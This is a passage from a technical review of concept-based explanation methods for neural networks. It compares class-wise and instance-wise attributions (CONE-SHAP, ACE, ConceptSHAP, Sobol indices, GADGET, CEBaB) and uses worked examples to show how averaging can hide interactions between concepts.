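Li and colleagues tested their class-wise rankings on 20 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with two tests that Ghorbani and colleagues had introduced with ACE. The tests resemble the deletion and insertion tests described earlier, in that one removes the highest-ranked concepts and the other adds them to an empty picture, but they record the network's accuracy instead of the logit. A good ranking gives low accuracy in the removal test and high accuracy in the adding test.

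The CONE-SHAP paper also measures faithfulness, defined as the correlation between the scores of the top five concepts and the fall in the network's output when each concept is removed. The table compares CONE-SHAP with ACE, with plain occlusion (removing one segment at a time) and with Shapley values estimated from random sets of segments.

| Method | Accuracy without the top concept | Accuracy without the top five | Accuracy with only the top five | Faithfulness |
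|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 60.97% | 17.88% | 48.57% | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 34.58% | 8.38% | 61.36% | 0.92 |
| Random sets | 34.48% | 5.91% | 63.36% | 0.93 |
| CONE-SHAP | 34.15% | 4.73% | 67.78% | 0.95 |

CONE-SHAP does best throughout, but plain occlusion achieves most of the same improvement over ACE. With the top five concepts removed, occlusion achieves 9.5 of CONE-SHAP's 13.15 percentage points of improvement. With only the top concept removed, occlusion and CONE-SHAP are less than half a point apart. Most of the gain thus comes from measuring the effect of removal, whereas ACE counts the signs of sensitivities. Accounting for interactions between segments adds less.

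The evidence for using both kinds of neighbour is even weaker. Accuracy after removing the top five concepts was 4.92% without physical neighbours and 4.86% without semantic neighbours. Li and colleagues conclude that both are necessary. The differences were larger when concepts were added, at 1.4 to 1.8 points, but with 20 classes and no margins of error, even these may be partly due to chance.

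The faithfulness test favours methods that score concepts by removal. For each concept, it averages the fall in the output over the $n$ pictures of the class and divides the result by the concept's number of segments. Suppose that the effects of removing several segments simply add up. The fall in each picture is then the sum of its segments' occlusion scores, so the test computes

$$\frac{1}{|C|}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{c \in C}\phi(c) = \frac{S_C}{n}.$$

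This is the class score from occlusion divided by a constant, so the correlation is exactly 1. Occlusion's 0.92 mainly indicates that the effects nearly add up. ACE calculates its scores without removing anything, so it doesn't have this advantage. Because the test divides by the number of segments, a class score that averages across segments also has an advantage over one that sums them within each picture.

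Two further criteria, coherency and complexity, also have problems. Coherency measures whether high-scoring concepts have activations similar to those of the whole image, and CONE-SHAP gets 0.93 against ACE's 0.41. Complexity measures how evenly importance is spread over the top five concepts, and Li and colleagues treat an even spread as a fault. ACE gets 1.59, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five equal scores, so its scores hardly distinguish between the concepts. But if five concepts were equally important to a network, an accurate method would also get the worst possible complexity score.

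Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, examined tests that remove picture regions in order of importance, and how much the results depend on how a region is removed. It can be replaced by a constant colour, part of another photograph or content generated by a model. They combined five types of replacement, four segment sizes and two networks into 40 versions of the test and ranked the same attribution methods with each. They obtained 17 different rankings when they removed the most important regions first, and 23 when they removed the least important first. The two networks had the same architecture but different training, and one still recognised pictures confidently when much of the area was a constant colour.

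Their results suggest that using the same kind of removal in the method and the test helps, but doesn't explain the whole advantage of Shapley values. On a measure that combines both orders of removal, Shapley values scored 0.47 when the method and the test used the same replacements, and 0.40 with the least favourable mismatch. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best alternative, scored 0.35, and removing one region at a time scored 0.33 even with matching replacements. These experiments ranked regions within single pictures. Li and colleagues' removal and adding tests used one ranking for a whole class, so they can't confirm CONE-SHAP's scores for single pictures. The only evidence in the paper for those scores is heatmaps of three example pictures and the three jeeps. Repeating the removal test with a separate ranking for each picture and a different type of replacement from the one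 used for the scores would fill this gap.

### Averaging over all pictures or only some

Suppose a class consists of 100 photographs of cars. Ten are taken from the driver's seat and show the steering wheel, which contributes 3.0 to the logit. The other 90 are taken from outside and show a window, which contributes 1.2. Eighty of these also show four wheel segments, which contribute 0.5 each. The analyst can average the contributions in three ways.

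| Concept | Photographs showing it | Mean per segment | Mean over photographs showing it | Mean over all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Wheels | 80 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Window | 90 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The three averages divide the same total by different numbers and produce three different rankings. The steering wheel ranks first in two of them and last in the third.

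De Santis and colleagues developed Visual-TCAV, which combines CAVs with integrated gradients. When a concept appeared in only some pictures of a class, they averaged its scores over the pictures that showed it. For the class "church", they scored pews and frescoes on pictures of interiors and steeples on pictures of exteriors. For concepts that belong to every member of the class, such as the dimples of golf balls, they used any picture of the class. They did this so that the scores would not depend on how often a concept appears.

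Such a score estimates how much pews matter when they are visible. It does not rank pews against steeples for churches in general, since the two scores come from different photographs. For that comparison, one also needs to know how common the concepts are. If $q$ is the share of pictures that show the concept, then

$$\text{mean over all} = q \times \text{mean where present} + (1-q)\times\text{mean where absent}.$$

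In the car example, the last term is zero, so the steering wheel's mean over all photographs is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.3. Reporting $q$ and the mean where the concept is present is more informative than reporting their product. For example, a watermark that adds 5 to the logit in two pictures out of a hundred has a mean of 0.1 over all of them, which looks negligible even though the watermark may determine the prediction in both pictures.

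The last term isn't always zero. Some scores measure a concept against its average amount, as the standardised concept values in the linear models do, so its absence can raise or lower the logit. The network may also have learned to use a concept's absence. In De Santis and colleagues' experiment with letter tags, one network recognised zebras by the absence of the two tags that belonged to other classes. Averaging only over pictures with a "T" would leave out the pictures in which the missing "T" helped the network recognise a zebra.

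This behaviour also occurs without artificial tags. *What is Missing?* (2026) examined channels in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 that were important for particular classes. Channels that responded to a class's own concepts often also responded to the absence of concepts from closely related classes. Because a missing concept has no segment to remove, the researchers instead inserted small patches into a corner of each picture and measured how far the channel's activation fell.

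Other ways of selecting pictures also affect the class score. Visser and colleagues, who score concepts on the difference between two logits, can average over all pictures that the network assigns to the target class, or only those that it confuses with the rival class. In their comparison of beagles and foxhounds, they used the pictures that the network classified as beagles. That average describes how the network arrives at the answer "beagle", but it leaves out the beagles that the network failed to recognise. Analysts should therefore describe which pictures they used to calculate a class score.

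### How often a concept comes first

Averages describe how much a concept contributes, but not on how many pictures it is the main reason for the prediction. Fel and colleagues measure this directly. They find the concept with the highest score on each picture and compute two numbers for the class. Prevalence is the share of pictures on which a given concept comes first. Reliability is the network's accuracy on those pictures. With $s_j(x)$ as the score of concept $j$ on picture $x$ and $X_k$ as the pictures of the class,

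$$\mathrm{prev}_j = \frac{|X_{k,j}|}{|X_k|}, \qquad \text{where}\quad X_{k,j} = \{x \in X_k : s_j(x) \ge s_i(x) \text{ for all } i\}.$$

The concepts come from non-negative factorisation at the penultimate layer, and their scores from integrated gradients. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel ranked first in 90% of the samples. The other concepts were the wedge shape of a lemon, green objects hanging on a tree, and a pile of round, yellow objects. When the pile ranked first, the network was right only 40% of the time.

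The 90% figure means that in one lemon picture out of ten, the main concept differed from the class's most frequent main concept. This is a measured rate of disagreement, which the jeep example lacks, but it covers only one class and one definition of disagreement.

Each picture has one leading concept (ignoring ties), so the network's accuracy on the class is the sum of each concept's prevalence times its reliability. A concept's prevalence therefore limits how much its low reliability can reduce that accuracy. The pile of yellow objects leads in at most 10% of the lemon samples, so errors on those samples make up at most 6% of the class. Low reliability doesn't prove that the concept caused the errors. Pictures of piles may be harder for other reasons, such as the small size of each fruit. Removing the concept from these pictures' activations and checking whether accuracy improves would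 help separate the two explanations.

Fel and colleagues also describe prevalence as how frequently the network encounters a concept, but their formula counts only the images in which that concept contributes more than any other. In the car example, the wheels have a prevalence of 80%, and the window and the steering wheel have 10% each. The window is visible in nine times as many photographs as the steering wheel, and its mean contribution over the class is 1.08, compared with 0.3 for the steering wheel. Yet the two look equally important by prevalence, because the window contributes most only in the ten outside shots without visible wheels.

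Prevalence also depends on how the extraction method divides the concepts. If it splits "wheels" into "front wheels" and "rear wheels", each contributing 1.0, the window becomes the largest contributor in all 90 outside photographs. Its prevalence rises from 10% to 90%, even though the network has not changed. Mean contributions are more robust to this split, because the means of the two new concepts still add up to 1.6.

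To explain an error, an analyst still needs the scores for the misclassified picture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the most important concepts for a class might not hold for an individual sample. In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, the network mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel texture, which is also the most prevalent concept for the lemon class. In another, it mistook a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape, which is the most important concept in at most a tenth of lemon pictures. An analyst looking only at the most prevalent concept would understand the first error but not the second.

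### Groups of pictures within a class

Pictures with the same leading concept can still differ in their other concepts, so Fel and colleagues also compare the full list of scores for each picture. They use the UMAP algorithm to arrange the pictures as points on a plane, with similar scores close together, and colour each point by its leading concept. In the resulting "strategic cluster graph", nearby points represent pictures that the network classified for similar reasons, even if their activations differ in other respects. For "espresso", the network relied on the coffee in the cup in the largest group of pictures, and on foam, latte art, transparent cups or the handle in other groups. For "zucchini", the groups included sliced zucchini, stacked zucchini and the plant's flower.

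Such a graph still requires someone to look at it. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, turn the groups into a numerical comparison. They treat each channel as a concept and compute its relevance to every prediction in a class. They then describe the resulting lists of scores, $\nu$, as a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i, \Sigma_i).$$

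Each distribution represents one group of pictures. Its weight $\lambda_i$ reflects the group's size, $\mu_i$ contains the group's average score for each concept, and $\Sigma_i$ describes how the scores vary. The researchers assign a new picture to the group under which its scores $\nu$ are most likely. The difference $\nu - \mu_i$ then shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual for that group.

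In the car example, the class averages are 0.3 for the steering wheel, 1.6 for the wheels and 1.08 for the window. A photograph from the driver's seat, with scores of 3.0, 0 and 0, looks very unusual for the class. If the ten such photographs form their own group, this photograph's scores equal the group's averages for all three concepts, so it is typical of cars seen from inside.

Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a flamingo picture on which the network used the concept "feather" about as much as usual for its group, "red color" less and "water" more. Using the class average as the standard instead would have mixed flamingos photographed from different distances and angles. The analyst has to choose the number of groups. A single group gives the class average again, and with too many, the standard for a picture may come from a few near copies of it.

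The groups also revealed problems in the ImageNet training data. Some showed cats in cartons or buckets, dogs with tennis balls, or wolves or lynxes behind fences, which suggests that the network had learned to use the surroundings. Others contained wrongly labelled pictures, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in the class "passenger car", which means a railway carriage. A new picture of a tiger could therefore closely match one of the "tiger cat" groups and pass as an ordinary member. A small difference from the nearest group is evidence that the network is treating the picture as it treated similar ones in training, but someone still has to inspect each group to check whether that treatment was correct.

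## Concepts that interact: when the average describes no single case

A concept can appear in every picture of a class, affect the logit each time, and still have a mean contribution of zero. Suppose that every photograph in a hypothetical "bicycle" class shows a rider, half of them outdoors and half indoors. Outdoors, the rider raises the bicycle logit by 1. Indoors, the rider lowers it by 1, because the network has learned to associate people pedalling indoors with exercise bikes. If $r$ is the amount of "rider" in a photograph, and $o$ and $i$ are the amounts of "outdoors" and "indoors", the logit is

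$$f = 2 + r\,(o - i).$$

An outdoor photograph ($r = 1$, $o = 1$, $i = 0$) has a logit of 3 and an indoor one has a logit of 1. Without the rider, both would have a logit of 2.

| Photographs | Mean contribution of "rider" | Mean of absolute values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Outdoors | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The class mean of 0 is correct, but no photograph has a contribution of 0. This happens because the concepts interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the amount of another. Splitting the class by setting makes the instance-wise and class-wise attributions agree, because each group's mean then equals the contribution on every photograph in the group.

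Without the split, changing the mix of photographs can reverse the sign of the mean. The mean is +0.4 when 70% of the photographs are outdoors and −0.4 when 30% are. The split only works if the analyst chooses the right property. Suppose 80% of the photographs taken in daylight are outdoors and 80% of the others are indoors. Splitting by daylight gives means of +0.6 and −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group, so most of the variation remains.

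The mean of absolute values does pick up the rider's contribution, but measurement noise alone can produce the same number. If the true contribution were zero everywhere and the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.25, the mean of absolute values would also be about 1. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst can split the class by setting and compute each group's signed mean on new photographs. If there were only noise, both means would be close to zero.

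Concepts cannot interact in this way at the penultimate layer, where the logit is a weighted sum. By that layer, the network must have separate activations for outdoor and indoor riders. For the same reason, the two averages that Visser and colleagues report, one of signed scores and one of absolute values, cannot reveal an interaction. Their concept amounts are never negative and the weights are fixed, so a concept's score has the same sign on every image, and the average of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the average signed score.

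A concept bottleneck model that ends in a weighted sum has the same limitation. If photographs with and without riders are equally common in both settings, the best-fitting weight for "rider" is 0. *LogicCBMs* (2025) adds learnable logic operations to concept-based models to represent such interactions. A single AND would be enough here. With a weight of −1 for "rider" and 2 for "rider AND outdoors", a rider would add 1 to the score outdoors and subtract 1 indoors.

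### Individual curves and their average

Statisticians have studied this problem for input features, such as the hour of the day or a person's age in a table of data. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) use the term aggregation bias when interactions make the average effect a poor representation of many individual cases. They start by drawing a curve for each row of the table. They vary one feature over its range while keeping the row's other features fixed, and record the model's prediction at each value. Averaging these curves gives the partial dependence curve, a common class-wise or "global" summary.

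In one simulation, the outcome rises by 3 for each unit of a feature $x_1$ when another feature, $x_3$, is positive, and falls by 3 otherwise. A small neural network trained on 500 such cases produced an almost flat average curve for $x_1$, which suggests that $x_1$ has no influence, while the curves for individual cases rose or fell steeply.

Their algorithm, GADGET, looks for a split that removes this variation. Let $h_i(t)$ be the curve of case $i$ at feature value $t$, after subtracting the curve's own mean so that only differences in shape count. For a region $A$ of the data, with average curve $\bar h_A$, the heterogeneity is

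$$\sum_t \sum_{i \in A} \big(h_i(t) - \bar h_A(t)\big)^2 .$$

GADGET tries every candidate feature and split point, chooses the split that leaves the least total heterogeneity across the two parts, and then repeats this within each part. In the simulation it split at $x_3 = -0.003$, almost exactly the correct point, and removed 98% of the heterogeneity. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) instead measures heterogeneity as the square root of the average squared deviation, which gives the typical gap between an individual effect and the average in the units of the output. For the bicycle class, this is the standard deviation in the table.

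The same pattern appears in real data. In a model that predicts hourly bike rentals, the hour of the day has one effect on working days, with peaks at rush hour and a dip around noon, and nearly the opposite effect on other days. The average curve shows neither effect accurately. A single split into working and non-working days removed 88% of the heterogeneity of the two features.

A second example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained their own model on its risk categories for 3,373 defendants, so the results describe that model, not COMPAS. On average, the predicted risk was slightly higher for African-American than for white defendants. GADGET divided the defendants by age, at about 32, and then by number of prior crimes. The effect of ethnicity was small for older defendants with few prior crimes and for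 younger ones with many, but larger in the other two groups. Someone who checked the model for bias using only the average would underestimate the difference in those two groups.

How many regions an analyst needs depends on the model. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the gap between individual and average curves remained after splitting, using test data from the bike-rental system. For three types of model, one split left 26% to 30% of the original gap, and three levels of splits, which can produce up to eight regions, left 3% or 4%. They note that the method works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. An effect that changes gradually with temperature may take many regions to describe. Splitting until each region contains only one case would remove all heterogeneity, but the regions would no longer summarise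 anything.

### What must hold for concepts

None of these experiments used concepts. The GRANITE paper mentions concepts in vision models only as a possible extension, and several things that are true of tabular data may not be true inside a network.

In tabular data, an analyst can change the hour without changing the temperature, but moving activations along a CAV for "rider" may also change the amount of "person" or "outdoors", because the directions overlap. With factorised concepts, the analyst can change one amount and keep the others fixed, but the resulting curve describes the rebuilt activations. Comparing the two settings also requires a CAV that represents a rider equally well in both. If all its example pictures were taken outdoors, the CAV may partly represent "outdoors", and a change of sign between the settings could come from the CAV rather than the network.

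Even in tabular data, changing one feature alone can create combinations that the model never saw in training, such as a winter day with summer temperatures. In another simulation, Herbinger and colleagues gave two features a correlation of 0.9. With individual curves from a neural network, the first split was on the correct feature in only 70% of 30 runs. With small changes around values that occurred together, it was correct in every run. This problem is likely to affect concepts too, because concepts such as wheels and windows tend to appear together. Small changes to the activations may be safer than removing a concept, although they measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

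Finally, GADGET can split the class only by a property on its list of candidates, so it cannot split by setting if nobody has labelled the setting and no extracted concept represents it. Dreyer and colleagues form groups from concept scores, which requires no such list and would separate riders at +1 from riders at −1. But the analyst would have to look at the pictures to discover that the groups differ in setting. A sensible approach for concepts would be to look for groups first, propose a property that explains them, and test the split on new pictures.

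### ConceptSHAP and the information in a concept

Some class-wise measures take interactions into account directly, without a split. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, starts from a set of concepts instead of a single one. It measures how much of the network's accuracy can be recovered from the set's scores alone. They train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, feed these into the rest of the original network, and compute the completeness score

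$$\eta(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy using the concepts in } S - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}} .$$

A concept's ConceptSHAP score is its Shapley value, calculated from $\eta$ instead of the logit.

An extreme case shows why the calculation needs whole sets of concepts. Suppose that each of $m$ concepts is present half the time, and that the output is 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Knowing all but one of them is no better than guessing, because the last concept can always reverse the output, while knowing all $m$ gives perfect accuracy. The full set therefore has a completeness of 1, any smaller set has a completeness of 0, and each concept gets a score of $1/m$.

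To apply ConceptSHAP to the bicycle network, we also need photographs without riders and a rival class. Suppose "exercise bike" always has a logit of 1.5, so the network chooses it only when there is a rider indoors. Suppose also that the network's choice is always correct, and that photographs with and without riders are equally common in each setting, with as many indoors as outdoors. Always guessing "bicycle" would then be right 75% of the time. Knowing only the setting, or only whether there is a rider, would not improve this accuracy, but knowing both would raise it to 100%. "Rider" and the setting therefore each get a ConceptSHAP score of ½. This score shows that the rider matters, which the mean contribution did not show, but it does not show that the rider's effect has opposite signs in the two settings.

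The result changes if every photograph shows a rider, as in the original class. The setting alone then determines the answer, so "setting" gets a score of 1 and "rider" gets 0, even though removing the rider from any of these photographs would still change the logit by 1. ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept helps to predict the network's answers across a collection, and a concept that is the same in every picture doesn't help, however strongly it affects the logit.

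An experiment with film reviews suggests that information and influence can also differ in practice. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. One was direct criticism ("awful", "waste"), and another was milder negative wording ("not", "doesn't"). Adding five phrases of direct criticism to the end of each review lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding five milder phrases lowered it only to 0.364. But the milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps to identify weakly negative reviews, which the direct criticism misses. However, the difference in scores is small, and the four scores add up to 0.90, when by definition their sum should equal the set's completeness of 0.97. Estimation error may therefore be large enough to affect which concept scores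 higher.

### Sobol indices and the lost sign

CRAFT scores concepts by how much the output varies when their amounts vary. For each image, Fel and colleagues multiply every concept's amount by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, and record the output $Y$. They do this many times and calculate the total Sobol index of each concept,

$$S_j^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim j}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_j}(Y \mid M_{\sim j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

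Here $M_j$ is the mask of concept $j$ and $M_{\sim j}$ stands for all the other masks. The numerator is the variance in the output from changing $M_j$ while the other masks stay fixed, averaged over their possible values. It therefore includes every interaction that involves the concept. Fel and colleagues chose this measure over TCAV's sensitivities because gradients are noisy, and more so in layers farther from the output.

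On an outdoor photograph of a rider, the masked logit is $2 + M_r M_o$. For a fixed $M_o$, its variance is $M_o^2/12$, which averages 1/36 over $M_o$. The total variance is 7/144, so the index of "rider" is 4/7, or about 0.57. On an indoor photograph, the masked logit is $2 - M_r M_i$. The minus sign does not affect the variance, so the index is again 0.57, and so is its mean over the class. All three levels of the table now agree, but only because the index does not include the sign, which caused the earlier disagreement.

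The index of the setting is also 0.57, so the two sum to 1.14. Both indices include the full interaction, so they are not shares of the output. At the penultimate layer, where there are no interactions, the indices add up to 1. For concepts with contributions $c_j = u_j\omega_{jk}$, each index is $c_j^2/\sum_i c_i^2$. Contributions of +3 and −1 give indices of 0.9 and 0.1, while +3 and −3 give 0.5 each. An analyst can recover the sign at this layer by also reporting the contributions. At earlier layers, a concept's contribution may change sign from image to image, so a split is necessary.

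Sobol indices can also show that a split is needed. The first-order index measures only the variation left after averaging over everything else, so comparing it with the total index isolates the interactions. Suppose we calculate both over a collection of photographs instead of over masks, and half of the photographs in each setting contain riders. "Rider" then has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5, so it matters only through its interaction with the setting. Herbinger and colleagues report the same pattern for working days in the bike-rental data. They also prove that if features are independent, the average squared gap between individual and average effects equals the difference between the two indices, measured in units of variance and summed over the features. Concepts are rarely independent, so for them the difference would be a warning sign of this gap rather than an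 exact measure of it.

### The inconsistency theorem

These examples raise the question of whether a better scoring rule could always make the two levels agree. In *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) prove that no rule can satisfy a set of plausible requirements. Their value function $\nu(x, S)$ measures how much a set of features $S$ is worth for an input $x$, and a rule $\varphi$ turns these values into a score for each feature. The value of $S$ for the whole dataset is $\nu(\mathcal X, S)$.

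They require two things of the relation between local and global scores. Value consistency demands that a set's global value be the mean of its local values, and importance consistency demands the same of a feature's scores:

$$\nu(\mathcal X, S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(x,S)\big], \qquad \varphi(\nu(\mathcal X), j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\nu(x), j)\big].$$

To these they add three axioms from earlier work on global scores. A feature's importance must be at least as large as the value it adds to all the other features together. Leaving other features out of the analysis must never make it more important. And the scores must be the smallest that satisfy both conditions. Only one rule meets all three, Marginal Contribution Importance (MCI), which gives a feature the largest gain it brings to any set:

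$$\mathrm{MCI}(\nu, j) = \max_{S \not\ni j}\,\big[\nu(S \cup \{j\}) - \nu(S)\big].$$

The proof uses the fact that the maximum of means can differ from the mean of maximums. The two consistency requirements imply that the MCI of the mean values equals the mean of the MCI scores. A dataset with just two inputs and two features, A and B, can contradict this.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Mean of the two inputs |
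|---|---|---|---|
| Value of no features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of A and B | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| MCI of A, from the values above | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MCI of B, from the values above | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The mean of the local MCI scores is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, but the scores calculated from the mean values are 0.5 and 1. (The paper prints 1.25 instead of 1.5, a slip that does not affect the proof.) On the first input, A adds most when B is already known, and on the second it adds most on its own. Averaging the values first combines each of these large contributions with a smaller one from the other input. This simple version uses the same rule at both levels. Harel and colleagues also prove a version that allows different rules, with an extra condition linking the values of single inputs to those of whole datasets.

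One solution is to give up the MCI axioms and use Shapley values, which are linear, so the Shapley value of an average is the average of the Shapley values. In the table, A gets 0.5 and B gets 1 whether we average before or after computing the Shapley values. For the same reason, Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP scores for separate classes, weighted by class size, average to the score for all classes. However, Shapley values violate the axiom about leaving features out. If two features contain the same information, worth 1 in total, each gets ½, and dropping one raises the other's score to 1. MCI gives each feature 1 whether or not the other is included.

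Which behaviour is better depends on what the scores should explain. The MCI axioms are meant for explaining data. For example, a biologist looking for genes linked to a disease would not want a gene to lose importance because another gene carries the same information. When the scores explain how a network treats a class, sharing the credit is usually acceptable and both consistency requirements are useful, so it is natural to drop the MCI axioms. An analyst who wants to keep MCI could instead give up importance consistency and treat the global score as a separate quantity rather than the mean of the local scores. The theorem therefore does not show that instance-wise and class-wise concept scores must conflict.

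A second theorem in the paper concerns the difference between explaining data and explaining a model. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, and two models predict the outcome perfectly, each using only one of the columns. A score that explains a model should be zero for the column that model doesn't use. If scores for the data had to match the scores for every perfect model, both columns would get zero, even though height determines the outcome.

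Even scores that are consistent in the theorem's sense can have an unrepresentative average. Harel and colleagues motivate their requirements with a loan model in which age is crucial overall but irrelevant to every individual applicant. Importance consistency rules that out, but when local scores can be negative, it still allows a feature to matter in every individual case and have no importance overall. The rider's scores of +1 and −1 average to 0, so they satisfy the requirement with a global score of 0. Taking absolute values reveals the influence but creates the same kind of gap as MCI, because the mean of the absolute values is 1 while the absolute value of the mean is 0.

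## Language models: a concept's effect on one text and on average

The examples so far changed a concept inside the network, by moving its activations. In a text, someone can change the concept in the input itself. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, illustrate this with a toy restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Rewriting the waiter as friendly changes the service and leaves the food and the decor alone. If $f(x)$ is a model's output for the text $x$, and $x^{c \to c'}$ is the same text with the concept changed from $c$ to $c'$, the effect of the change is

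$$e(x) = f(x^{c \to c'}) - f(x), \qquad \bar e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x e(x).$$

The first quantity, called the individual causal concept effect, is an instance-wise attribution. The second, the causal concept effect, is the average of the first over $n$ texts, so it is a class-wise attribution. Neither requires a CAV or access to the network's layers.

### Three questions about the same edits

Suppose an edit changes "quiet" to "loud" in four reviews. The edit raises the predicted rating by one star in the two reviews of sports bars and lowers it by one star in the two reviews of bistros. Suppose also that we use two explanation methods to predict these effects.

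| | True effect | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sports bar | +1 | 0 | +1.3 |
| Each bistro | −1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Mean of absolute values | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean error per review | | 1 | 0.3 |

As with the riders in the bicycle class, the signed mean gives the overall direction of a concept's effect, and the mean of absolute values gives its strength. Method A gets the signed mean exactly right. Method B has a far lower mean error per review, which shows whether someone can rely on a method for a particular review. A method can therefore rank first in one test and last in another for the same model.

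The result also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. Abraham and colleagues define an "absolute causal concept effect" that averages over texts first and then takes the absolute value. A change from good to bad then doesn't cancel the reverse change, but the effects for the sports bars and the bistros still cancel, so the result here is 0 rather than 1.

### Rewritten restaurant reviews

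CEBaB is a dataset for testing such predictions. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them. Each rewrite was supposed to achieve one goal, such as making the food bad or removing any mention of the service, and leave everything else unchanged. The result was 15,089 texts covering four aspects: food, service, ambiance and noise. Five people judged each aspect as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated each whole review from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority judgement of the edited aspect matched the goal.

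The researchers then trained four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network) to predict the star rating. People had also rated the edited reviews, so we can compare the average change in a model's rating after an edit with the average change in people's ratings. For edits from negative to positive, the average changes in stars were as follows.

| Aspect | People's ratings | BERT's predictions |
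|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned. The order is the same, but service changed BERT's ratings by almost half a star more than it changed people's. An average like this can reveal a general bias in a model, but not which reviews it affects.

Effects on single reviews vary more, because a review can be rewritten in many ways to meet the same goal. The dataset contains 176 pairs of rewrites that share an original review and a goal. Most of these pairs differed by at most one star in their final rating, but one star is more than the average effect of the noise concept.

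### Predicting the effect on one review

In the main test, each explanation method predicts $e(x)$ for single reviews. Here the model outputs five probabilities, one for each star rating, so the effect is a vector. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the predicted and true vectors (0 means the same direction, 1 perpendicular and 2 opposite). A second measure compares only their lengths, and Euclidean distance reflects both. The table gives the average errors for BERT.

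| Method | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Regression on the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Removing the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| One average for all reviews | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Matching, the simple baseline, predicts what would happen if the food were bad by finding another real review with bad food and the same service, ambiance and noise, then subtracting the model's output for the original review from its output for the match. It requires no assumptions about how the network works, yet only the regression and the removal method outperform it on any measure.

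TCAV and ConceptSHAP normally describe whole classes, so Abraham and colleagues adapted them to single texts. They used TCAV's sensitivities without the final count of signs, and changed ConceptSHAP to divide up the probabilities for one text instead of the accuracy over many. They also trained the CAVs to separate reviews that mention an aspect from reviews that do not, so a CAV for "food" points towards talk about food, whether praise or complaint.

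Neither method received the direction of the edit, which explains much of TCAV's result. Suppose TCAV gives the same vector to a review and to its rewritten version. If the cosine between this vector and the effect of the edit is $\rho$, the cosine for the reverse edit is $-\rho$, because the effect is reversed. The two distances are $1-\rho$ and $1+\rho$, which average 1 however well the vector captures the role of food. The score of 1.00 therefore does not show that the sensitivities are meaningless. They measure the effect of a small push towards "food", while the test measures the effect of changing good food to bad.

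The missing information does not fully explain the methods' errors, however. If a review praises the food, any edit of that aspect must remove or reverse the praise, so the review is often enough to infer the direction. The removal method, INLP, was not given the direction either, yet it had the lowest error for direction. It deletes from the activations whatever a linear classifier can use to detect the concept, then records how the output changes. Its low error may be because deleting praise tends to lower the rating and deleting a complaint tends to raise it.

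The row for a single average is the most direct test of applying a class-wise score to one case. This method subtracts the model's mean output on all reviews with bad food from its mean output on all reviews with good food, and predicts the same effect for every review. It got the direction right more often than chance, but its error for size was 0.62, little better than the 0.67 of a random guess. Restaurants with good food often have good service too, so the difference between the two groups includes some of the effect of service. This causes part of the error and is separate from the effect of averaging. The regression separates the aspects and reduced the error to 0.54.

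Even a perfectly measured average can be a poor prediction. Suppose that an edit changes a model's probability of "positive" from 0 to 1 in 20 reviews out of 100 and has no effect on the other 80. The true average effect is 0.2. Used as a prediction for each review, it is wrong by 0.8 in 20 cases and by 0.2 in 80, a mean error of 0.32. Someone who predicted no effect at all would have a mean error of only 0.20. (With squared errors the average does better, at 0.16 against 0.20.)

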